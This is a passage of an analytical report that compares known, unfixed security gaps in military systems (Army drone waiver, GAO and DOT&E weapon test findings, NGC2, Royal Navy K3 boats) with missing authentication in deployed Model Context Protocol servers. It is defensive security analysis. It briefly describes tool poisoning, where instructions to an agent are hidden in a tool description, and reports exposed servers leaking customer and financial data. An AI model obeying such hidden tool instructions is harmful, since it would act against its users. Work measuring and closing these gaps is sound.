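The best argument for the waiver is that the Army has a limited number of security reviewers, and it lets them spend less time on cheap, isolated drones and more on systems whose failure would do the most damage. An attacker who compromises a networked drone might reach other military systems, whereas the damage from an isolated drone is more likely to stop with the unit that flies it.

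But isolation protects only the network. A drone in a closed loop still receives commands and sends back pictures by radio. If those signals are unprotected, an enemy can exploit them to harm the troops operating the drone. The insurgents who watched Predator video didn't need access to a military computer network.

The requirement to protect transmitted data is the only safeguard on the list that clearly addresses this danger. The memorandum does not specify what counts as protection, whether "data" includes commands to the drone, or who checks compliance. A careful commander might require encryption and authentication, while another might decide that short-lived video needs neither. The exclusion of intelligence collection is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the Army does not define "intelligence collection" and almost any drone with a camera gathers information about the enemy.

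Because the waiver removes the approval process, nobody has to write an assessment report that lists a missing protection or a plan for adding it. The memorandum is a kind of risk acceptance, with a name and a date, but it covers a whole class of drones and identifies no particular gap. If an enemy later exploits an unprotected control link, investigators may find that the Army accepted more risk in general but be unable to show that anyone knew the link was unprotected.

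The Army described the guidance as interim but gave it no end date, as the Pentagon had done with its small-drone exemption in 2011.

*Ensuring Government Use of Secure Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), a White House policy for civilian agencies, gives them a framework for addressing information security risks when they buy drones, including risks to the federal information drones transmit. It does not cover the Defense Department or intelligence operations. A civilian agency that maps a forest therefore has a process for examining a drone's data link before purchase, while an Army unit that keeps its drones off the network can skip the formal review. The difference is partly defensible because the forest agency is not competing with an enemy to field drones quickly, but someone is much more likely to try to intercept the Army unit's signals.

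### What changed later in 2026

The Pentagon is rewriting the approval process for all its systems. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a 2026 conference in Baltimore that "compliance does not equal security", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. She wants to replace periodic checklists with continuous monitoring, and to have offices accept one another's reviews instead of repeating them.

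Her criticism of checklists is fair. A system can have complete paperwork and still be badly protected, and a new threat can go unnoticed between yearly reviews. But continuous monitoring needs data from the system. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a September 2025 chart that the reforms build on, includes a step in which systems send data to a monitoring service. A drone that has to stay off the network cannot easily do that, so the drones that no longer need approval may also be the hardest to monitor.

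On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a single office to oversee unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the office's director power to set and enforce joint technical standards for small and medium-sized drones, and to halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. The director could solve the colonels' problem by paying once for a protected control link and requiring it on every new drone. But the memorandum describes speed of execution as "paramount", mentions cybersecurity only in connection with supply chains, and does not mention encryption.

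Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a later Hegseth memorandum, dated 5 November, about weapons that bring down hostile drones. It requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force. The order does not apply to the Army's own drones. There is a good case for it, because a base without defenses is in danger while it waits, and recording the risk of a delay is as sensible as recording the risk of a security gap. However, the Army no longer requires the file in which an official would record a security gap in small drones that stay off the network.

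## How common are known but unfixed gaps in other military systems?

The Pentagon found serious security flaws in nearly all the major US weapon programs it tested between 2012 and 2017. It is much harder to tell how often officials knew about a flaw and left it in place, because test reports only sometimes record what the program office already knew. Documented examples show that the Predator was not an isolated case, but nobody has published a count.

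### What the auditors found in 2018

The broadest evidence comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests on selected weapons and interviewed test organizations, the NSA and nine program offices (the teams that manage a weapon's purchase). They chose the nine offices deliberately, to cover every service and include weapons with many connections to others, so the interviews illustrate some officials' thinking but can't be used to estimate how common it was.

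Nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that an adversary could use to disrupt their missions. In one test, a team of two gained full control of a weapon system in a day. Other teams could copy, change or delete a system's data. Some programs did better. One system blocked remote outsiders, but not authorized users or people who could get physically close to it.

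GAO attributes these results partly to basic failings such as poor password management and unencrypted communications. In its detailed example of missing encryption, a weapon system gave users only the access their jobs required, but this restriction failed because messages inside the system were unencrypted, which let an ordinary user obtain an administrator's access. GAO does not report how many systems lacked encryption, or whether any lacked it on a command and control channel, so its findings are weak evidence that open links like the Predator's were common.

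A later finding is closer to the Predator's problem. In its fiscal 2023 report, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio had "caused critical mission disruptions". This shows that radio links and receivers were a practical weakness, but it doesn't show that anyone knew about the weaknesses beforehand or that encryption would have prevented the disruptions.

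The Pentagon sorts adversaries into four tiers of skill, and those in the second-lowest can attack easily accessible unencrypted networks with publicly available tools. An official who leaves out encryption therefore cannot assume that only a major power will benefit, which is roughly what officials assumed about the Predator.

Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team briefly made a system unavailable, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A third system detected the intrusion, but it gave so many warnings that its operators had stopped paying attention. An official who has "no evidence" of an attack may therefore have no good way of noticing one. This matters more when someone quietly reads or alters data than when someone steals an aircraft, because the crew would probably notice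 the theft.

To publish its findings, GAO withheld the names of the weapons, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone fixed a particular flaw. Most were still in development, and their program offices had a chance to correct the flaws before the weapons reached troops. The near-universal failure rate therefore describes weapons late in development rather than weapons in service.

The tests probably missed many flaws, however. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, while a determined adversary could spend months or years on the same system. One team had only 41 hours with its system, and another could not test a contractor's network on which the weapon depended. Testers generally looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every weakness.

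### Flaws that program offices already knew about

According to one test report that GAO reviewed, a program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment of its system by the time of the next test. The testers used the same vulnerabilities to gain control of the system. In another case, testers exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

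The first case covers a single system, so it does not show that the Pentagon as a whole repairs only 5 percent of known flaws. It is also unclear whether anyone decided to leave the flaws in place. Program officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, it had not been implemented, and they blamed contractor error. If that is true, nobody formally accepted the risk or set the problem aside the way senior Joint Staff officers had with the Predator's video. Contractor error would explain why the fix did not arrive, but an office keeping track of 20 flaws should still have noticed that 19 remained.

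The evidence of deliberate delay is better for weapons already in service. Officials from one program said they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons must return to particular locations to be patched. GAO accepts that delaying or even forgoing a patch can be justified, since a bad update that would be an inconvenience in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. But it concludes that some weapons operate with known vulnerabilities, possibly for long periods.

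A delayed patch is usually a smaller problem than missing encryption, because the patch already exists and the delay ends when testing is complete. No similar routine process would have encrypted the Predator's video.

General warnings about computer security differ from knowledge of a specific gap. The National Research Council warned in 1991 that society was becoming more vulnerable to attacks on computer systems, and GAO reported in 1996 that attackers had seized control of entire defense systems. These warnings should have led the Pentagon to look for flaws in its weapons. But no program office learned from them that its own weapon lacked a particular protection, so the warnings alone do not make every flaw discovered later a known gap.

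According to officials and outside experts, the Pentagon put little emphasis on cybersecurity when buying weapons until around 2014. Its main requirements policy did not call for programs to include resistance to cyberattack among a weapon's most important requirements. Test officials told GAO that program offices had tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments, reasoning that they should not be evaluated against a requirement they did not have. An office that avoided an assessment could later say truthfully that it did not know about the flaws. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity.

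### Why some officials rejected the results

Many program officials GAO interviewed believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials from one agency could not cite any test results and instead listed the protections they had installed. Such a list is poor evidence of security, because testers routinely defeated protections that were present but badly implemented.

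Other program officials had test results but thought the tests were unfair. Officials from one program objected that testers had more information about the system and more access to it than a real adversary would have. Officials from another complained that the testers had asked them for design details, which amounted to having the program office point out its own weak spots.

This objection has some merit. A weakness that testers find only with the designers' help may be hard for an enemy to find, and an official with a limited budget can reasonably fix other things first. But the test organizations and the NSA replied that the extra information makes up for the time and money that testers lack. An adversary with years to work might learn the same details without help. The objection also does not account for the results that testers achieved with simple tools and publicly available information.

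Several officials thought weapons were safer than ordinary computer systems because they typically had no direct internet connection. GAO responded that weapons have less obvious points of entry, such as radio and radar receivers. The Army used reasoning similar to the officials' in 2026, when it dropped the approval requirement for small drones that stay off its network.

In these disputed cases, testers had told the program office about a flaw, so the flaw was not unknown. But officials who sincerely thought the test result was unrealistic were not knowingly leaving a serious gap in place. Someone other than the program office has to judge the evidence to resolve such a dispute.

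### What has changed since 2018

GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found that selected Pentagon programs had carried out or planned more cybersecurity testing during development than earlier programs had. Officials also had better access to expertise and more guidance.

Contracts had improved less. GAO examined contracts from five programs and found that three programs' contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. In its guidance, the Pentagon warns, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." A missing requirement makes a later fix more expensive, because the contractor has delivered what it promised and can charge for the addition.

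GAO recommended in March 2021 that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps tell their programs how to write cybersecurity requirements into contracts. The Air Force already had such guidance, and the Army issued its own a year later. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish the Navy's and Marine Corps' guidance by the end of fiscal 2028, seven and a half years after the recommendation. Writing the guidance requires no new technology. The Navy updated its general acquisition rules in 2022 to stress cybersecurity, but the update does not cover contracts.

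GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programs were completing cybersecurity assessments before key events than a year earlier. Among programs on the Pentagon's rapid development pathway, which is meant to take no more than five years, only 4 of 19 had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before moving to another pathway, compared with 3 of 12 the previous year. Both shares are low, and the difference between them is too small to mean much. Several programs planned other cybersecurity tests later than the guidance recommended, so a late or missing assessment does not mean that a weapon will go untested.

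The Air Force plans to give the B-52 bomber new engines and a new radar, and each program intends to run two key cybersecurity tests after production begins. The guidance in force during GAO's review recommended running these tests during development, because program offices have less time and money to fix flaws later. If the tests reveal a serious flaw, officials will have to choose between delaying the upgrade and fielding it with a known gap.

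The program offices have reasons to accept this. The radar is a mature design that some fighters already carry, and the B-52's existing radar and engines are aging. The engine program also plans 18 months of flight testing before it modifies the first production aircraft. But a radar that works well in a fighter may still have security flaws, particularly where engineers connect it to a bomber's older equipment.

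The test office's own figures are more encouraging. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to withstand the threats they would meet in combat. Over the previous nine years, the share was 40 of 132, or 30 percent. DOT&E does not seem to have become more lenient in general, because it rated a smaller share of systems operationally effective in fiscal 2025 than over those nine years.

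But twelve systems are too few to establish an improvement. If the true rate had stayed at 30 percent, a group of 12 would include six or more survivable systems about 12 percent of the time. The group also leaves out systems that DOT&E could not judge. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports that year, DOT&E lacked the data to assess at least one aspect of performance. Cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason the other six systems fell short, which suggests that the weaknesses GAO described in 2018 remain common.

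Some limits on testing also remain. DOT&E reported that certain networks and subsystems were still off-limits to its cyber testers in fiscal 2025. A year earlier, it had acknowledged in its annual report that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against cyber threats and other emerging technologies (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*).

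### What officials knew in individual cases

The cases with reasonably good evidence vary a great deal in what responsible people knew.

| Case | Who knew what | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli drone video, 1997 | The military knew the video was unencrypted and believed enemies could not interpret it | Known and accepted |
| MAVLink message signing | The developers made authentication optional; a given drone's operator may not have known | Known to developers |
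| Weapons awaiting patches | Program officials knew that patches existed | Known and deferred |
| Unnamed US system with 20 flaws | The program office knew of the flaws and had a solution | Known; the fix did not happen |
| US programs that rejected test results | Testers reported flaws; officials thought the tests unrealistic | Disputed |
| Army NGC2 prototype, 2025 | The Army's own reviewer recorded the deficiencies | Known; it is unclear how much remains |
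| Royal Navy K3 Scout boats, 2026 | The Navy learned of the problem from a routine assessment | Unknown until discovered |

Only the Israeli case closely resembles the Predator's, although Israeli commanders also had encrypted drones, an alternative that American commanders lacked.

### The Army's warning about its own network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a system for sharing information and orders across Army units. It belongs to a network modernization effort that GAO (2026) describes as part of one of the Army's six modernization priorities. In 2025, the defense company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

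On 5 September 2025, within months of the award, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official in the Army chief information officer's office, signed an internal memo about the prototype's security. Stone, writing for Reuters, quotes its central complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The first problem is a failure of authorization, and the second would make misuse hard to detect. The Army also could not verify that the software was secure.

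Chiulli recommended treating the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetected access. The memo also criticized a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to ExecutiveGov. The same schedule pressure led the Air Force to field the first ROVER terminals without encryption.

The Army has since said it mitigated several, not necessarily all, of the risks, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. By August 2026, units including the 4th Infantry Division were testing NGC2. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told reporters that building the whole system first and then taking it apart for security scans "would take forever". Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that security teams instead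 scan new software continuously, and that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before operational use.

This approach makes sense for software that changes often, and it addresses the complaint that the Army could not verify the code. Scanning code does less to address the other two complaints, because secure software can still show information to the wrong people if they have too much access. The Army may have fixed those problems separately. But the public evidence for the repairs is statements by the officials responsible for the system, without independent test results.

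NGC2 compares well with the Predator in one respect, because a named official identified its problems in writing while it was a prototype, before thousands of users depended on it. If the repairs are as extensive as the Army suggests, the review worked. The public knows about the case only because someone gave the memo to journalists.

### A weakness that came with the cameras

The Royal Navy's K3 Scout boats are a contrasting case because nobody in the Navy appears to have known about the weakness when the boats entered service. The British company Kraken Technology Group makes the K3 Scout, an uncrewed surveillance boat. The Navy had bought a £12 million fleet since March 2026 for its Coastal Forces Squadron and the commando unit 47 Commando.

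In August, TechRadar's *Royal Navy special forces drones caught quietly sending secret heartbeat signals* reported, citing The Telegraph, that a routine cybersecurity assessment had found the boats' cameras exchanging "heartbeat" messages with an internet address in China. Devices normally send these messages to show that they are still running. Kraken had bought the cameras from an overseas manufacturer, and there had reportedly been assurances about the components' security before they were fitted. Kraken later admitted that checks on the components' origin had failed.

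The consequences are less certain. The Ministry of Defence found no evidence that anyone had compromised its data or systems, and Kraken said it was confident that no sensitive information had leaked. Both had an interest in reassuring the public. Alicia Kearns, the opposition's shadow security minister, spoke of cameras "found recording our special forces". A surveillance camera records the people around it, but nobody has published evidence that such recordings reached China. An address in China also doesn't establish that the Chinese government received the messages.

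Inspecting components and monitoring their traffic could have helped with the cameras, but a deadline for fixing known gaps would not have. The Air Force would have learned little new about the Predator from such inspection and monitoring.

The Navy removed the boats' internet connectivity, a simpler remedy than the Predator's retrofit. *Royal Navy Cuts Camera Access After China-Linked Traffic* (Ticong, 2026) also reported the removal. The Navy may still have lost something useful, depending on what the crews had used the connection for.

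### What never reaches the public record

A list of public cases omits gaps that officials fixed in secret, so it overstates the share of gaps that go unfixed. It also omits gaps that nobody found, so it understates the total number of gaps.

Publicly known cases can understate both how often officials fix the flaws they know about and how many flaws remain. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group of weapons has 100 serious flaws. Testers find 40, and program offices quietly fix 30 of those and leave the other 10 unfixed. Auditors or journalists then reveal 4 of the 10. Officials have fixed three quarters of the flaws they knew about, but the public sees only four unfixed ones and may conclude that officials never repair anything. The public also has no way to tell from those four cases that 70 flaws remain.

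Secrecy prevents outsiders from calculating how often officials leave a known gap open. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E helped run exercises in which one team searched military networks for weaknesses while defenders and system owners worked alongside it and sometimes fixed problems almost immediately. Its annual report describes those fixes only in general terms. DOT&E also took part in tests of military and civilian data links that year, but its public account gives no results. This secrecy is reasonable, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an enemy.

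Undiscovered flaws are probably the larger omission, since GAO thought in 2018 that the Pentagon knew about only a small part of the total. GAO's sample also covered only major programs, which generally cost at least several hundred million dollars. Cheaper systems may have fewer weaknesses because they are simpler, or more because they receive less scrutiny, and GAO's findings don't show which.

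The number of known gaps also depends on the amount of testing. Senator Warren's office (2026), citing GAO, reports that staffing changes cut DOT&E's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, and that the number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173. DOT&E attributes part of the drop in programs to merging some entries and removing programs that no longer met its criteria. However, GAO (2026) found in June that the staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight.

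The fastest-moving programs are the most likely to escape attention. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February only 15 of roughly 110 rapid development efforts were on DOT&E's list, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work on them. Some DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the rapid pathway to avoid certain testing requirements. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's concern that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

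Less testing could reduce the number of known gaps without making the weapons any safer. Program offices would have fewer reports to act on, and after an attack it would be harder to establish whether anyone had known about the weakness.

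## Do deployed AI agents have the same gaps, and for the same reasons?

The developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) disclosed a missing protection themselves, whereas outsiders usually learn of one in a weapon from an auditor or a leak. MCP's *Overview* (2024), part of the first specification, states that authentication and authorization "are not currently part of the core MCP specification" and that the protocol's developers were considering ways to add them. Until then, developers who wanted to check who was calling a server could devise their own method.

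MCP's designers therefore knew about the gap from the beginning, and the evidence for this is better than any evidence from the 1990s about the Predator. There is much less evidence about the people who run individual MCP servers and decide whether those servers accept calls from strangers.

### How authentication became optional

The November 2024 version of MCP already allowed calls over a network. A speaker in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* recalled that MCP launched with one way to reach programs on the user's computer and another to reach remote servers, but with "no authentication at all".

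Model Context Protocol (2025), a specification published in March 2025, added an authorization scheme that uses OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without handing over their password. The scheme was not mandatory: "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." Developers who adopted it had to follow OAuth 2.1.

The next two versions improved the scheme. In the March 2025 version's main example, the MCP server issued its own access tokens, which made its developer responsible for a complicated piece of security software. The June 2025 version gave the server the simpler job of checking tokens issued by a separate authorization server. It also required an agent's software to name the server it wants a token for, so that a malicious server cannot collect tokens that work elsewhere (change list, Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November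 2025 version let servers ask users for permissions in stages (change list, Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Authorization is still optional in the fifth and latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from July 2026. If developers adopt authorization, their MCP servers must not pass a caller's token on to another service. An agent's software must check which authorization server answered it, if that server identifies itself. The change list for this version, Model Context Protocol (2026), also prohibits reusing one authorization server's credentials with another.

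Model Context Protocol (2026), a release announcement, describes the identity check as a defense that takes little work and counters an attack that is more common with MCP because one client deals with many servers. For now, the developers only recommend that authorization servers identify themselves, but they expect a future version to make clients reject responses that lack the identification.

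These rules apply only if someone decides to use authorization. A server can fully comply with the July 2026 version of the specification and still accept calls from anyone. This is reasonable for a server that offers weather reports or public documentation, which may not need to know who is calling, but authorization is also optional for a server that can change a company's records.

Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' roadmap, updated on 16 November 2026, acknowledges another weakness. MCP authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", but the caller is increasingly an agent working for a user who isn't present. Existing servers often rely instead on API keys, which are secret strings that users paste in, and on other long-lived credentials. The maintainers have made agent identity a priority, but the next version is now due on 30 March 2027 instead of December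 2026, and the roadmap is not a firm commitment. The delay so far is a few months, compared with years for the Reaper's encrypted link.

### What researchers counted

Security companies have published several counts of MCP servers on the public internet. In 2025, Knostic searched for them with its own software and Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, then checked a sample of the servers by hand (Goldberg, *Exposing the Unseen*). In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a smaller count from the cyber risk company Bitsight.

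Censys began scanning for MCP servers on 24 April 2026 and published the results of its first four days. It recorded which tools each server advertised but did not run them. For *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, the cloud security company Wiz did call tools to see whether they returned real data, but avoided those that could change or delete anything.

All of these companies sell security products or services, and alarming numbers can bring them customers. Academic researchers have since made their own measurements. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines to find 28,715 candidate addresses, contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 live servers. They reviewed 100 by hand and found one false positive. *Exposed by Design* (2026) combined eleven data sources with tests of the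 servers' behavior. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) searched a large collection of servers, including many with no remote version, for security problems.

| Source | When | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | Servers on the internet | 1,862 found; all 119 in the sample listed their tools to anonymous callers |
| SiliconANGLE, on Bitsight | December 2025 | Servers with no authorization controls | Roughly 1,000 |
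| Censys | April and May 2026 | Services that answered its scan | 12,520 on 28 April; over 21,000 by 6 May |
| Wiz | 2026 | Exposed servers in cloud environments | About 70% listed their tools to anonymous callers; about 42% returned real data; about 10% exposed a sensitive system |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | Live remote servers | 7,973, of which 40.55% had no authentication |
| *Exposed by Design* | July 2026 | Servers that passed a confirmation test | 640; of the 414 tested further, 91.8% lacked OAuth |
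| *Same Name, Different Server* | September 2026 | Published servers, remote or not | 14,353, of which about 6.8% had unauthenticated network exposure |

### Reachable, unauthenticated and harmful

The results vary so widely partly because the researchers counted different things. A server is reachable if it responds to connections from the internet. It is unauthenticated if it carries out requests from unknown senders, and harmful if those senders can obtain or change something that matters.

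In Wiz's figures, about 70 of every 100 exposed servers listed their tools to an anonymous caller, 42 returned real data and 10 exposed a sensitive system. Wiz points out that a well-built server can list its tools to everyone and still refuse to run them for anonymous callers, so Knostic's result doesn't show that all 119 servers would have carried out an anonymous request. If the 119 were a random sample, fewer than 2.5 percent of the servers Knostic found probably hid their tool lists. But a search for servers that describe themselves to anonymous callers may miss servers that don't.

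Real data can also be harmless. Censys found servers offering news, weather and recipes. It suspected that one server, which appeared to hold a company's production keys, was a decoy for attackers. Zhou and colleagues examined randomly chosen servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data.

A server without OAuth may still use another form of authentication. In the sample that Zhou and colleagues studied, about 70 percent of servers lacked OAuth, but only 41 percent had no authentication at all. The other 29 percent used a fixed token or an API key. The 91.8 percent in *Exposed by Design* probably overstates the share of open servers for the same reason.

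*Exposed by Design* also reports 687 tools that can run system commands without access controls. Censys had earlier reported the same number for services that offered control of the underlying system, so the paper's finding may not be independent.

The 41 percent is the best available estimate for remote servers because Zhou and colleagues distinguished the kinds of authentication and checked some of their results by hand. It could be too high because they kept only addresses that returned a valid answer to an opening message, which may have excluded some servers that immediately reject unauthenticated requests. Servers inside company networks, which their search could not reach, may differ from those on the public internet.

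The much lower figure in *Same Name, Different Server* comes from a different population, in which many servers run only on a user's computer and have no remote caller to authenticate. Almost one server in ten raised a warning for network exposure, and the estimate fell to 6.8 percent after adjusting for false alarms. The paper also looked for tool poisoning, the most widely discussed attack specific to MCP, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in a tool's description. It found no cases among the 14,353 servers.

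### Why the totals do not show a trend

The swings in these totals probably don't reflect real changes in the number of exposed servers. The totals almost halved in late 2025, rose about twelvefold by April 2026 and then fell by more than 90 percent by July. But Knostic and Bitsight searched in different ways, and *Exposed by Design* counted only the 640 servers it could confirm, out of more than 21,000 it described as detectable.

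The units differ as well. Censys counted services, including 177 at a single internet address. More than 40 percent of all the services it counted had the same set of tools as at least one other, so many may be copies of one product. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates by address and port, but later discarded 387 servers from a smaller group as redundant.

Even the increase in Censys's own data is hard to interpret. Its total rose by more than two thirds in eight days, soon after scanning began. Censys expected its numbers to change quickly because its scanners were still finding servers and because adoption was growing, and the two totals don't show how much each contributed.

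*Exposed by Design* reports that 41.6 percent of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between two rounds of measurement, and interprets this as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly and without a security review. Some probably do, but a developer might equally have switched off a demonstration or moved a server to a new address. Establishing a reliable trend would require repeated scans with the same method, after the scanner had had time to find most of the existing servers.

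### A customer database open to anyone

One server that Zhou and colleagues examined gave access to a company's customer records. The company intended it for internal use but mistakenly left out all authentication, so anyone who could connect could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the problem to the company, which they do not name, and it was entered in the public catalog of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510. It is unclear whether anyone else had read the records before then.

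The incident differs from the Predator case in that nobody had weighed the danger to customers and accepted it. MCP's designers knew that a server could run without authentication, but the company apparently did not know that its own server was doing so. By the standard used for the military cases, this was an undiscovered deployment mistake, even though it arose from a known weakness in the protocol's design.

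Optional authentication makes such a mistake easy to miss, because employees using the customer database would have got their answers whether or not the server checked who they were. By contrast, a missing encryption key on a ROVER terminal would have left soldiers without a picture.

Wiz also found other servers with sensitive records. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login, and another revealed an organization's unresolved security problems. It reports that some of the open servers belonged to Fortune 500 companies, so the problem is not confined to hobbyists. Wiz doesn't name the companies or say whether their staff knew the servers were open.

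### Which military reasons carry over?

Military officials attributed the Predator's unencrypted video to cost, schedule, the need to share the video, and a low opinion of local adversaries. All four reasons have some counterpart in MCP, but the evidence that they influenced the protocol's designers is stronger than the evidence that they influence the people who deploy servers.

The low expected threat is well documented for local use. In Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), David Soria Parra, a co-creator of MCP who works at Anthropic, said that the first iteration ran only on the user's own computer, where authentication "does not become very important to you" because a program there already has full access. This is a good reason, because asking the tool to authenticate the agent adds little if the user starts both.

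Soria Parra's account doesn't explain why the first public version lacked authentication for remote servers. That version could already connect to them, as the March 2025 change list, Model Context Protocol (2025), confirms by describing a replacement for the original connection method. Soria Parra may have been recalling an earlier, internal version. He also said that the team had expected to add internet connections eventually. The designers may have thought that few people would use remote servers at first, but that is an inference.

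MCP's developers took only about four months to revise their assumption in response to a change in how people would use the protocol. They published their authorization scheme in March 2025, and the next month one of MCP's creators told Latent Space that he believed most servers would eventually be remote and would therefore need some form of authorization. The Pentagon's assumption about local adversaries, by contrast, lasted from the Bosnia campaign until troops found the laptops in Iraq.

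Operators may leave security gaps because they expect little threat, but this is only a guess at their motives. Someone who puts a small demonstration online may reasonably think that nobody will look for it. That assumption is no longer safe, because the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, has described automated probes for MCP servers and other AI software. The existence of these probes doesn't show how often they find anything valuable.

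Interoperability was an obstacle to authentication. OAuth was designed for developers who register a program with each service beforehand. Agents do not know in advance which MCP servers they will encounter, as the software engineer Kenton Varda explained (quoted in Willison, 2025). Soria Parra told Stack Overflow the same thing and said that MCP's developers had to change or add to OAuth to make it work. Air forces faced a similar problem with allied receivers that nobody had listed.

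In March 2025 the developers responded by recommending dynamic client registration, which lets an agent's software introduce itself to a server automatically. Varda says that practically nobody had implemented this before MCP, and it has turned out to be hard to do well. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers that supported it (a different sample from Knostic's 119). They found 325 flaws of various kinds, with at least one on every server, and 96.6 percent of the servers had flaws in the registration process. The July 2026 version discourages new use of dynamic client registration and prefers a different method.

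A server with such a flaw has protection that fails, which is a different problem from having none. Still, the results suggest that the need to connect strangers delayed authentication and then weakened it. They do not show that authentication was impossible, and after March 2025 there was a published way to provide it.

Interoperability is a much better reason to admit unknown callers to a public service than to an internal one. The company with the customer database knew who its employees were, so it had no need to admit anyone it couldn't identify.

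The need to support older versions can also slow improvements. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) advised people building MCP servers to check which version their clients supported, and noted that the June 2025 version was more widely implemented than the November 2025 version. A server that requires the newest protections may lose users whose software is older. That is a reason to support an older form of authentication for a while, but it doesn't justify letting anyone connect without authentication.

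Authentication mainly requires time and expertise from developers. Den Delimarsky, who later became one of MCP's core maintainers, argued in *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* (den.dev) that MCP's first authorization scheme required a lot of work and that "most developers are not security experts." He wanted them to use established identity services instead of writing their own. The June 2025 version moved in that direction, and Anthropic said that the July 2026 version lets servers connect to common corporate login systems without workarounds. Authentication should therefore take less time and expertise than it did, although in March 2026 Soria Parra still described MCP as "difficult in implementing at times, mostly because of OAuth".

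Simpler protections exist, however, such as fixed tokens and API keys. They are less suitable for services with many users and can be misused if stolen, but they keep out casual strangers. The effort of implementing OAuth is therefore a convincing explanation for why a server lacks it, but a weaker explanation for why a server has no authentication at all.

The evidence for schedule pressure is the weakest. MCP's creators told Latent Space they worried that formal standards bodies would slow them down in a field that moves as fast as AI. But on authorization, they said in the same interview that they preferred to add only what they were sure of, because a mistake in a protocol is hard to undo without breaking software that already depends on it. That is a reason to wait before choosing a scheme, and the first scheme had to be redesigned within three months, which suggests their caution was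 reasonable. It would be an inference to say that Anthropic left authentication out to meet a launch date.

The people deploying servers are plausibly rushing, but that claim comes from outsiders. Bitsight's *It's 2 AM* blames developers who overlook the documentation in their rush to get things working, and Censys writes that organizations "appear to be" deploying servers faster than they learn to secure them. Neither quotes an operator who chose speed over security. For ROVER, by contrast, an Air Force officer who knew the program described the haste.

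### Software is easy to update, but old versions persist

Adding caller authentication to an MCP server doesn't require new hardware or a recall, as securing a military aircraft can. The protocol has also gone through five versions in less than two years. One of the military's better excuses for delay therefore doesn't apply to MCP, but old software is still in use.

Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers it examined still accepted the original version of MCP, which had no authorization scheme. But in April 2026, Censys found that 89.4 percent of the services in its scan used the March 2025 version and only 8.3 percent used the original.

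The two companies may have examined different servers, but much of the conflict could also come from which protocol version each scan requested. In versions before July 2026, the client named a protocol version when it first connected. A server that supports several versions may agree to whichever one the client names, so each scan's results could partly reflect the version its own software requested. If so, Wiz's finding shows only that the servers still accept the original version, and their operators may have updated them.

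Censys described the March 2025 version of MCP as the latest, but MCP's developers had already published two newer ones. Only 1.7 percent of the services in Censys's data used either. This is consistent with slow updating, but the same uncertainty about the scanner's request applies.

*Same Name, Different Server* provides better evidence that old software is riskier. Among servers that declared the remote connection method that MCP's developers replaced in March 2025, 44.2 percent had at least one serious security finding, compared with 12.3 percent of those using its replacement. The researchers regard the old method as a sign of older, less well-maintained code. Only 308 servers declared it, about 2 percent of the collection, so most of the servers with serious findings were not among them.

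Updating alone would not close the gap, because even the newest version leaves authorization optional. A server on the original version can also have a sound check on callers that its developer added separately. The version number is therefore a poor guide to whether a server is protected.

### From watching to giving orders

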